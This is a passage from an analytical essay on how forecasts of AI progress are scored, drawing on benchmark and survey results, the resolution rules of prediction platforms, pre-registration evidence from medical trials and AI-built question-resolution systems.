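| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60, or 0.61 after o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
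| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was very close on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. Some participants had an advantage because OpenAI announced o3's results after the survey had opened, and the organizers updated the reference scores several weeks later. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that o3 had beaten the early median for FrontierMath a year before the deadline. People who answered before and after the announcement had very different information, so comparing them fairly would require the date of each answer.

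The revenue forecast has a similar problem. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The forecasters expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the figure they saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so nearly half of the error, measured as a ratio, came from the old starting figure. The rest came from the forecasters underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold in a year.

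Changes made by other people also affected the survey, despite its fixed wording. Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for a model. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, so the organizers had to annul the question on it. The median forecasts on the other three were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26. The median forecast for persuasion was 40%. If OpenAI had kept that category, the average over all four questions would have been 0.28 if the persuasion rating rose and 0.23 if it didn't.

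### Time horizon and mathematics in LEAP

LEAP's forecasts were further off, and mostly in the same direction. For FrontierMath, the median expert expected the best score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Since a record score can't fall, we already know that most of these medians were too low.

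In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asked respondents to predict the longest time horizon any model would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was within 20 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

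LEAP asked its panelists twice how important AI will be overall by 2040, using a scale on which credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The wording stayed the same, so these are ordinary updates to their forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute had already seen similar errors in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores 38 of the tournament's questions, including four about AI results. On those four, experts in the field gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. For an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, the experts gave 8.6%, close to Christiano's 8%, and the superforecasters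 gave 2.3%.

These forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got, so they didn't underestimate technological progress in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than simply extending the current trend. Accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to people's views on the danger from AI, so the results don't show whose long-term warnings to believe.

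LEAP also misreported one of its own results. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any software engineer. But the institute had asked what share of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario in 2030. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid", would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected its wording after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The question and the answers did not change, but anyone who had quoted the "23% chance" had credited the experts with a forecast they did not make.

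### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The largest recorded effect of question wording comes from surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The research project AI Impacts surveyed 352 of them in 2016 and 738 in 2022. It asked 2,778 researchers almost the same questions for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
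|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation can be fully automated | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues treat the occupation milestone as also requiring businesses to deploy the machines. But AI Impacts asked when occupations would become automatable, and told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

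A more likely reason is that people picture different things. AI Impacts asked for dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, before it asked about all occupations, which may have brought harder cases to mind. It also asked some respondents for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. The second format tends to produce later dates.

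Journalists had access to both results, and VentureBeat reported the first in its headline, *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. It could instead have reported the second, that full automation was more than 90 years away. If the surveyed researchers are judged on their forecasts in 2047, they will be able to cite whichever date looks more accurate.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combined the answers to both questions. By his analysis, the researchers gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These dates also depend on how he turned each person's three answers into a full curve and how he averaged the curves. A 55-year range is of little use for planning, but it represents the answers better than either median alone.

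The researchers did better on milestones much more specific than "every task". In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reported that of 12 such milestones they had dated in 2016, they had predicted six too early and six too late. The only one to fall outside the range they were 90% sure of was beating people at the video game *Angry Birds*, which AI had not yet done.

### An unsolved problem in mathematics

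AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In December 2024, their median date for AI to solve an open mathematics problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one by then. AI solved another, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

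The median was off by almost 28 years on a question that leaves little room for redefinition. Some researchers may still have thought 2026 was possible, since a median date doesn't show how likely they considered earlier years.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts on a version of this question from the summer of 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. This version is easier to satisfy because it counts assistance. Even so, the 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. The experts also disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving a chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

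### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared several groups' forecasts in October. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd is a LEAP panelist and scored his own forecasts alongside the others.

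| Question | Forecast by others | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most: about 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $225 billion | $100 billion by July |
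| Work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | Most: 4% | Interval that included the outcome | 5.7% |
| Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | Experts: 10% | 7% | Solved in September 2026 |

When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, people accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he underestimated the pace of progress. He was still more accurate than most panelists on FrontierMath and the time horizon. On the Millennium problem his score is slightly worse than the median expert's, at 0.86, and his revenue forecast looks too high. He says he placed many of his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also hadn't appreciated that on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

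The figure for work assisted by AI supports his conclusion less than it appears to. LEAP had shown panelists a starting value of 2% for November 2024, and most expected the share to double in a little over a year. The economists who produced the 2% estimate later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the midpoint is right, the share grew by only about 40%, so most panelists underestimated its level and overestimated its growth.

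Todd's other results are also not fully independent, because faster progress in AI raises benchmark scores, time horizons and probably revenue together. The five misses in the table may mostly reflect one large mistake about speed. But the AI 2025 forecasters overestimated public concern by a factor of three, and most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

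His verdict on company leaders is harder to check, because many of their forecasts come from interviews and essays, in which they chose their own wording. He suggests that things they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits this range if it refers to the share of merged lines at Anthropic written by AI, which reached 90% about 14 to 18 months after he spoke. Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 fits less well. A proper comparison would require the leaders to answer LEAP's questions before the outcomes were known.

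### Ajeya Cotra's ten tasks

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI 2025 survey, published ten predictions in mid-January 2026. For each of five categories, she named a task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She graded them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

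| Category | Task at about 80% | Status in August | Task at about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not yet |
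| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

When AI agents began to settle open questions in mathematics that summer, Cotra assumed that her prediction about a mathematics paper had been met. Several people then told her that agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper alone. Her wording, to "write a paper" from scratch, supports them. But she had been thinking mainly about the mathematics, and she concluded that AI had met the prediction "in spirit". Her prediction combined two abilities, finding a proof and explaining it, and she had no reason to notice this until AI acquired the first before the second.

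Fable thought an AI had probably organized a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it, but Sol disagreed. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but left the verdict open, partly because AI might be able to do it if someone paid for enough setup and computing. Her question, like the Metaculus question on weakly general AI, left unclear whether the ability would be enough or a documented example was needed.

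These two cases have a large effect on Cotra's score. If the paper counts and the party doesn't, her average Brier score is 0.22. If the reverse is true, it is 0.10. Both scores are calculated as if the year had ended in August, with the other eight verdicts as in the table and "probably done" counted as done. Calling the paper a success for AI makes her score worse, so she wasn't choosing the reading that favored her.

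The ambiguity also affects Cotra's conclusion that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied about five successes by the end of the year, or about three by 13 August at a steady rate. Without the paper, there were three successes by that date, as expected. With it, there were four, a third more than expected. Cotra based her estimate on an overall impression of the five categories, not on this count, but with so few tasks, one ambiguous verdict can change whether progress appears to be on schedule or ahead of it.

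Before the next round, she could split the prediction about the paper in two, one about the proof and one about the writing. Splitting it now for the 2026 score would redefine it, even if she announced the change. She could avoid this by publishing the score under both readings.

### Discounting a task after a machine does it

Sceptics can redefine success without changing a benchmark, by saying that a task requires intelligence and then, once a machine does it, deciding that it never did. Musser described the whole field doing this after chess and Go. But a field's tests can change without any one person changing theirs, because new critics bring their own. To show that a particular sceptic redefined success, one needs their statements from before and after the machine did the task, and evidence that they didn't admit the change.

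The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter partly fits this description. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, not just skill at chess. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, he told the New York Times that he had once thought chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. His speculation was wrong, but he announced the redefinition and had a good reason for it, since Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else. In 2023 he said publicly that language models had shaken his beliefs about how far machines were from human thinking.

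Gary Marcus was clearly wrong about recent progress in mathematics, but Todd does not identify any redefinition by him. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something like the breakthroughs of 2026. According to Todd, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". It would be a redefinition if Marcus now argued that proving famous theorems had never been a sign of intelligence, but Todd quotes no such argument. Marcus also agreed in writing to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, which limits how far he can discount them later.

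Other doubters have handled the change well. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), he quoted that sentence, said it had probably been true at the time, and explained why he now thought the models were close. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, which gives him an interest in the new view, but readers can see both statements. François Chollet has kept roughly the same definition of intelligence since 2019, even as his benchmarks changed.

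The accusation of quietly moving the goalposts fits these four sceptics poorly. Four people are too few to clear sceptics as a group, especially since well-known critics leave an unusually good record of what they said. The accusation better fits anonymous remarks about what "real" intelligence requires, because nobody can find the earlier statement to compare them with.

Discounting a task can also be correct. Cotra notes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Most questions in LEAP and the AI 2025 survey probably have the same bias, since organizers can only score what they can specify. A sceptic can state this objection in advance as a prediction, for example that AI will solve more open problems in mathematics before it can organize a wedding. Cotra's grades from August support that prediction so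 far.

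## Rules for resolving and registering forecasts

Cotra both wrote and graded her predictions, so she had to decide herself what "write a paper" meant. Forecasting platforms have published rules for such cases. These rules differ on who decides the outcome, whether anyone may edit a question after people have forecast on it, and what happens when the wording doesn't fit the event.

### How Metaculus handles a question

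Any logged-in user of Metaculus can propose a question. Elected volunteer moderators review it, usually within a week or two, and may ask for changes. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, writers should define their terms, cover edge cases and name a fallback in case a data source disappears. They should also apply Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it definitively. A question about whether an AI will show a goal that its creators didn't give it fails this test, because people haven't agreed on how to recognize such a goal.

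The guidelines also rule out most questions that would take the site's administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, with an exception for important ones. This favors events that somebody already reports over quantities that nobody does, such as the share of the world's code that AI writes.

Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question once it is open, and it typically notes any change in both the question's text and the comments. Administrators can still clarify the wording if they think this is fair to people who have already forecast. Metaculus says clarifications are most likely when the question is new, when its criteria contradict each other, or when the clarification fills a gap without changing the meaning much. If a named source becomes obsolete, administrators try to replace it with an equivalent one unless the question forbids this. A question about one AI leaderboard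 could therefore be resolved using another.

After forecasting closes, an administrator either resolves the question as yes, no, a number or a date, or ends it without scoring anyone. Metaculus labels an unscored question "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, for example because news reports conflict, and "annulled" if the facts are clear but the question didn't anticipate them. Metaculus introduced the "annulled" label in April 2023.

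A forecaster who disagrees with how Metaculus resolved a question can alert the administrators, who sometimes change the resolution. They demand stronger evidence for complaints made after a question has closed if nobody raised the problem while it was open. This makes it harder for forecasters to wait until they have lost before claiming that a question was ambiguous. Metaculus' *Rules for Competitions* leave final resolutions to its "sole discretion", so nobody outside the company hears appeals.

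Metaculus also tries to avoid questions that can realistically end only in "yes" or annulment. Suppose a question asks whether an AI has ever secretly copied itself out of a laboratory, and nobody could disprove it. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 5% would still score better by answering 99%, because the forecast will be scored only if the question resolves as "yes".

### Who decides on other platforms

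| Platform | Who decides | If the wording is unclear | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Its administrators | They clarify, interpret or annul | No outside appeal |
| Manifold | The question's creator | The creator interprets; moderators step in if the creator is inactive | The creator may have bet on the outcome |
| Kalshi | Its staff | They interpret the rules | The company judges its own wording |
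| Polymarket | Holders of a cryptocurrency, if someone disputes the outcome | The company may post a clarification before the vote | Voters may have bet on the outcome |

Manifold tells its moderators to correct a resolution if everyone agrees that it is wrong, but to leave it alone if it can be defended, even poorly. When a creator is inactive and the criteria are unclear, three moderators have to agree on an interpretation, or they cancel the market. A creator who profits from an ambiguous resolution usually gets only a warning the first time. That would be a weak rule if large sums were at stake, but most Manifold users bet play money.

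On Kalshi, where people bet real money, a staff member decides how a question resolves. *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. Kalshi used the first figure in the New York Times and kept to it when the newspaper published a higher one the next day. AI questions also need a rule for revised figures, because evaluators such as METR sometimes correct their results months later.

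Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote to resolve disputes on Polymarket. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners, so each wants to vote with the majority. Voters can therefore settle on any answer they expect others to choose, though the designers expect them to settle on the truth because it is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. In a 2025 market on a US–Ukrainian minerals deal, Polymarket recommended "no" two minutes before voting ended, saw that "yes" was winning, and switched its recommendation. The final vote was 99% for "yes", although Astral Codex Ten reports that the apparent deal had fallen through.

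Many voters also have a stake in the result. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 markets that UMA holders had resolved over four months. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the market they were judging, and in every case they voted for the side they had bet on. This contradicts Polymarket's description of UMA holders as "an impartial arbiter". It doesn't prove that they voted dishonestly, because a person who believes the answer is "yes" will both bet and vote that way, and it doesn't show that they changed any outcomes.

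A June 2026 dispute on Polymarket shows how much a late clarification can matter. Traders had bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins in the last days of May. Within hours, the price implied an 81% chance of "yes", according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. Polymarket then explained that the deadline applied to when a sale was confirmed, not when it took place, and the price fell almost to zero. Traders twice challenged a "no" outcome before about 98.6% of the voting power supported it, as The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports. Polymarket announced its interpretation openly, but only after the sale was disclosed, when everyone could see who would gain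 from it.

These cases are exceptions. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, and considers the minerals deal the only outright failure among the disputes it discusses. The others came from real ambiguity that no judge could have removed.

### One gold medal, several outcomes

AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad led to different outcomes on different markets. The Polymarket market *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* attracted 929 traders and about $1 million in bets. Its rules opened with the condition that the market would resolve "yes" if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of the year. They then listed two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad prize, with a win in either counting as "yes".

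Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold standard in July but won neither prize. A trader who had bet on "yes" could argue that the opening sentence had come true, and that the rules gave the prizes as one route to "yes" without excluding others. A trader who had bet on "no" could answer that the judge must rely on the resolution sources, and neither reported a win. The market price reflected the second reading.

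The disagreement had been visible months earlier. The rules of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* didn't mention the prizes. A commenter there noticed that the chance was about 30% on real-money markets and about 70% on Manifold. Another guessed that the real-money markets were about open-source AI. If so, much of the 40-point gap came from the wording, and quoting the 30% as the chance of an AI reaching gold would have misled readers.

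| Market | What it required besides a gold-medal score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Confirmation from one of two named prizes, on the stricter reading | "No" at 99.9 cents |
| Manifold, on the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky | Acknowledgement by either man | Yes |
| Manifold, on a list of science Olympiads | Nothing further | Yes |
| Manifold, on publicly accessible AI | Some people outside the company could already use the system | No |

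The last of these, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved "no" on 29 July. This doesn't conflict with the two "yes" results, because its title included the extra condition. Polymarket's title didn't mention the prizes, although Metaculus warns in its guidelines against titles that mislead readers about how a question might resolve. Polymarket then reused the wording for *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, where "yes" traded at 82 cents at one point.

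Other AI markets contain simple mistakes. The rules in Accrue's *Grok 5 released by...?* required Anthropic to announce the release, although Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. Somebody probably copied them from a market about Claude. Taken literally, they made a "yes" almost impossible. Two markets on the best AI model, listed three weeks apart, used different columns of the same leaderboard. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* used the score, while Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* used the rank and broke ties in favor of the higher score. The change probably doesn't affect which model comes first, but a trader who assumed the rules were the same would have had to check to know that.

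### Pre-registration and the evidence from medicine

Forecasting platforms record forecasts and the criteria for resolving them before the outcome is known, so their users pre-register automatically. A company head who makes a forecast in an interview would have to pre-register it separately, by recording the prediction, its probability and the rule for grading it in a public archive.

A forecaster who doesn't want to reveal a prediction yet can publish a hash of it, a short code computed from the text. Changing one letter changes the code, so readers can later check that the forecaster hasn't altered the prediction. But someone could publish five hashes, each for a prediction of AGI in a different year, and reveal only the one that came true. Registration therefore also has to show how many predictions each person has registered.

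Medical researchers face a similar temptation to choose their main measure after seeing the data. A heart drug trial might measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and more. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of ten independent measures, it has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of appearing to work on at least one. Researchers could then call that one their main measure and report a success. To prevent this, trial registries ask them to name their main measure, called the primary outcome, in advance.

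*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials that a US government institute had funded to test drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all registered, only 2 (8%) did. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. Without registration, their researchers could have presented that measure as the main result.

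Registration may not explain all of the fall from 57% to 8%. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved by 2000, which made it harder for new drugs to improve on it, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest effects. Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods rather than assigning trials to register or not. The 12 trials that found benefits on other outcomes are more direct evidence, because each gave researchers an opportunity to switch outcomes.

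The COMPare project then tested whether researchers report the outcomes they specified in advance. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 against their registry entries or protocols (*COMPare: a prospective cohort study correcting and monitoring 58 misreported trials in real time*, 2019). On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial, about 360 in all, without disclosing that these were new.

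The team wrote to the five journals about the 58 trials that needed correcting. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days, and two published none. All five had endorsed reporting guidelines under which authors are supposed to disclose such changes.

Registration made switching detectable, but few people checked for it until COMPare did, and most of the articles stayed uncorrected afterwards. An AI forecaster who archives a prediction and later cites a different test probably won't be caught unless someone is assigned to compare the two texts. The comparison also has to appear where people read the new claim. A correction published three months later will reach few of the people who saw the original headline.

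### "AI will write 90% of code" as a question

Dario Amodei's March 2025 forecast didn't specify most of what was needed to test it. A more precise version written that month could have read, "Will AI write at least 90% of the lines of code that 20 software companies merge between 11 August and 10 September 2025?" These rules would specify the seven elements.

| Element | Rule | What it prevents |
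|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI model produces the text of the code. People may give instructions and review the result | Counting code that a person wrote with AI advice |
| Measure | Lines added or changed, as they stand when merged. A line that a person rewrote counts as human. Copied libraries and automatic formatting don't count | Adding scripts that nobody merges |
| Threshold | 90% or more, averaged over the companies with equal weight | Letting one very large company decide the result |
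| Scope | 20 companies drawn by lot before 30 April from the 200 that employ the most programmers in the United States. If one declines, the next in the draw replaces it | Choosing companies after seeing their results |
| Date | Code merged from 11 August to 10 September 2025, with a verdict by 31 October | Waiting for a better month |
| Conditions | Any AI tools, in normal work. No pay or targets may depend on the AI's share | Padding the count |
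| Judge | An auditor with no stake in an AI company, who checks a random sample of merged code against the tools' logs | Self-grading |

The auditor would also need a rule for lines whose author is unknown. Suppose the auditor can use the logs to trace 84% of lines to AI and 10% to people, leaving 6% unknown. If the unknown lines count as human, the AI's share is 84%. If they count as AI's, its share is 90% and the forecast comes true. If they are left out, its share is 84 / 94, or 89.4%, and the forecast narrowly misses. Any of these rules would do if the forecaster chose it in March, though leaving out the unknown lines is probably the most neutral.

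If fewer than 12 companies supplied usable data, the auditor would annul the question. Companies that agree to an audit may be more enthusiastic about AI than those that decline, which would raise the share. The question would still have resolved "no" by a wide margin on the figures available in 2025. Amodei would also have had to state a probability, because these rules determine only whether the prediction came true.

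Auditing 20 companies takes far longer than Metaculus's 15 minutes. An easier question would ask whether Anthropic will state in an official document that Claude wrote at least 90% of the lines it merged in that month. Anyone could resolve it quickly, but "no" might mean only that Anthropic published nothing, and the company could decide the result. The head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase once did something similar as a joke when he ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words, because people had bet on whether anyone would say them. A company can always decide the result of a question about what it will announce, so such a question should carry less weight than one about what outsiders can observe.

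### Logs, question sets and councils

Public edit logs are the easiest remedy. The Manifold market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, has a dated note showing that its title changed in July 2024 from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". A trader who had read "by 2025" as "before 2025 begins" could see when the wording changed. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, an AI model summarizes the creator's comments as dated updates below the criteria, so traders don't have to search the discussion.

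Logging a rule change makes it visible but doesn't undo the harm to people who had already made forecasts. A platform could save everyone's forecast when someone edits a question and, if the old and new wordings lead to different outcomes, score the saved forecasts under the old wording. This would take more work than annulling the question, but it would keep the forecasts in people's track records.

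When no single measure captures a claim, it helps to ask several questions. Metaculus suggests replacing "Will the US decline as a world power?" with questions about its rank by GDP, the dollar's role as a reserve currency and the size of its debt. Amodei's forecast could similarly have been split into four questions about merged lines at the 20 companies, merged lines at Anthropic, the share of engineers' tasks that AI does, and the number of employed programmers. His later claim about Anthropic and his critics' complaint about jobs would then have had separate answers.

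A set of questions also gives the forecaster more chances to find a success and advertise it, like a clinical trial that measures ten outcomes. The forecaster should name the main question in advance and report all the answers together. The forecaster also should not count four related hits as four independent successes.

For questions that need judgement, Metaculus sometimes names a Resolution Council, one or more people with the authority to decide. It reserves councils for questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site. A council makes a question less likely to go unscored, but forecasters must then predict the council's decision as well as the event. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the council will judge it correctly 90% of the time. The chance of a "yes" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. That is close to 70%, but the gap grows if nobody knows how the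 council thinks.

*Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly" selling it meant or what counted as a restaurant, so the two sides needed an arbiter to define the terms. They could have asked in 2016 how the arbiter would rule on, say, a café that sold one cultured burger a week. A council that resolves an AI question could publish rulings on a dozen invented cases before forecasting opens, and forecasters would learn much more from those than from the members' names.

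### Ledgers kept by other people

Third parties can also record and grade predictions. AI Forecast Ledger lists 11 well-known forecasts. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five, with one hit and four misses, including Amodei's forecast about code. Each entry shows a quotation, the grading rule, archived sources and a dated history of the verdict. Two AI models check the result.

Its grading rules show why a ledger also needs checking. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The ledger counts this as a hit only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and marks it as missed because their number grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton's quoted claim was about performance, which a headcount doesn't measure. His forecast may well have failed on that test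 too. Some critics of Amodei also replaced a measure of performance with a measure of employment.

The ledger's only hit is Yudkowsky's prediction of an AI gold medal at the Olympiad, although he had given it a chance of only "at least 16%". Grading forecasts as "hit" or "missed" discards the probability, which a Brier score would take into account. The ledger is also limited to "the loudest public predictions", so its 20% hit rate is weak evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are in general.

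When two AI models agree on a verdict, they may have confirmed only that the evidence fits the ledger's rule. Someone also has to check that the rule fits the prediction, and it is best to ask the forecaster before the deadline. Whoever keeps the ledger could send each forecaster the proposed rule, then publish any objection or record that the forecaster did not reply.

Metaculus has pages on public figures that list their predictions with sources and dates, next to related questions on the site. The questions needn't match the predictions exactly, so the pages are more useful for context than for grading the predictions. Sarma and colleagues recommend permanent validation of the most influential models of AI progress by institutions independent of the organizations whose futures the models predict.

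### AI systems that write and resolve questions

Checking thousands of forecasts by hand is slow, so some researchers want AI to do it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasting tools, built an AI system that writes forecasting questions and resolves them (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026).

The system started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions from them and added resolution criteria. Other agents then rated each question on quality, clarity and whether an AI could resolve it. The system kept only questions with the top rating on all three, which left 1,499 after duplicates were removed. All were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

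In January, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome. Their answers differed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 resolved those. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the 1,499 questions by hand.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors in the 100 checked resolutions | 4: two wrong answers and two missed annulments |
| Estimated error rate of the resolver | 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%) |
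| Questions that needed annulment, in the 100 checked | 3, of which the system caught one |
| Estimated share of questions that need annulment | 3.9% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) |
| Historical share on Metaculus | About 8% |

The estimates are slightly higher than the raw counts because the researchers' statistical method allows for the small sample. They conclude that their questions are better specified than those on Metaculus, but the evidence is weak. The interval for their own rate just includes 8%. Their questions ran for at most three months, while many on Metaculus run for years, which leaves more time for changes that the wording doesn't cover. A separate group of human forecasters rated 149 of the questions and rejected about 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

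Annulment was the system's main weakness. A rate of 3.9% implies that about 58 of the 1,499 questions should have been annulled, but the system annulled only five, all because Opus 4.5 argued for it. The Gemini agents tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Bosse and colleagues also found that agents had difficulty confirming that an obscure event had not happened, since the absence of reports is weak evidence.

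An error rate of about 5% may be acceptable for comparing forecasters over hundreds of questions, but it is too high for a single question on which a company's reputation depends. But the human expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. It would be sensible for AI to resolve every question and for people to check those on which the agents disagree, a random sample of the rest, and any that someone disputes.

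Current models are much stronger than January's, so a new test would probably find fewer errors. But none of the study's 12 topic groups was about AI progress. Using models to resolve AI forecasts also creates a conflict of interest that doesn't arise with hurricanes, because a model from Google or Anthropic might have to decide whether its own maker met a target. Using models from several companies would reduce that risk, as would publishing their reasoning.

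AI could be even more useful before a question opens. Astral Codex Ten favors the idea of having language models draft the rules, because they can list many edge cases, though they might invent some. Even a quick check by a model would probably have caught the error in the rule that required Anthropic, rather than xAI, to announce Grok 5.

### Objections to precise rules

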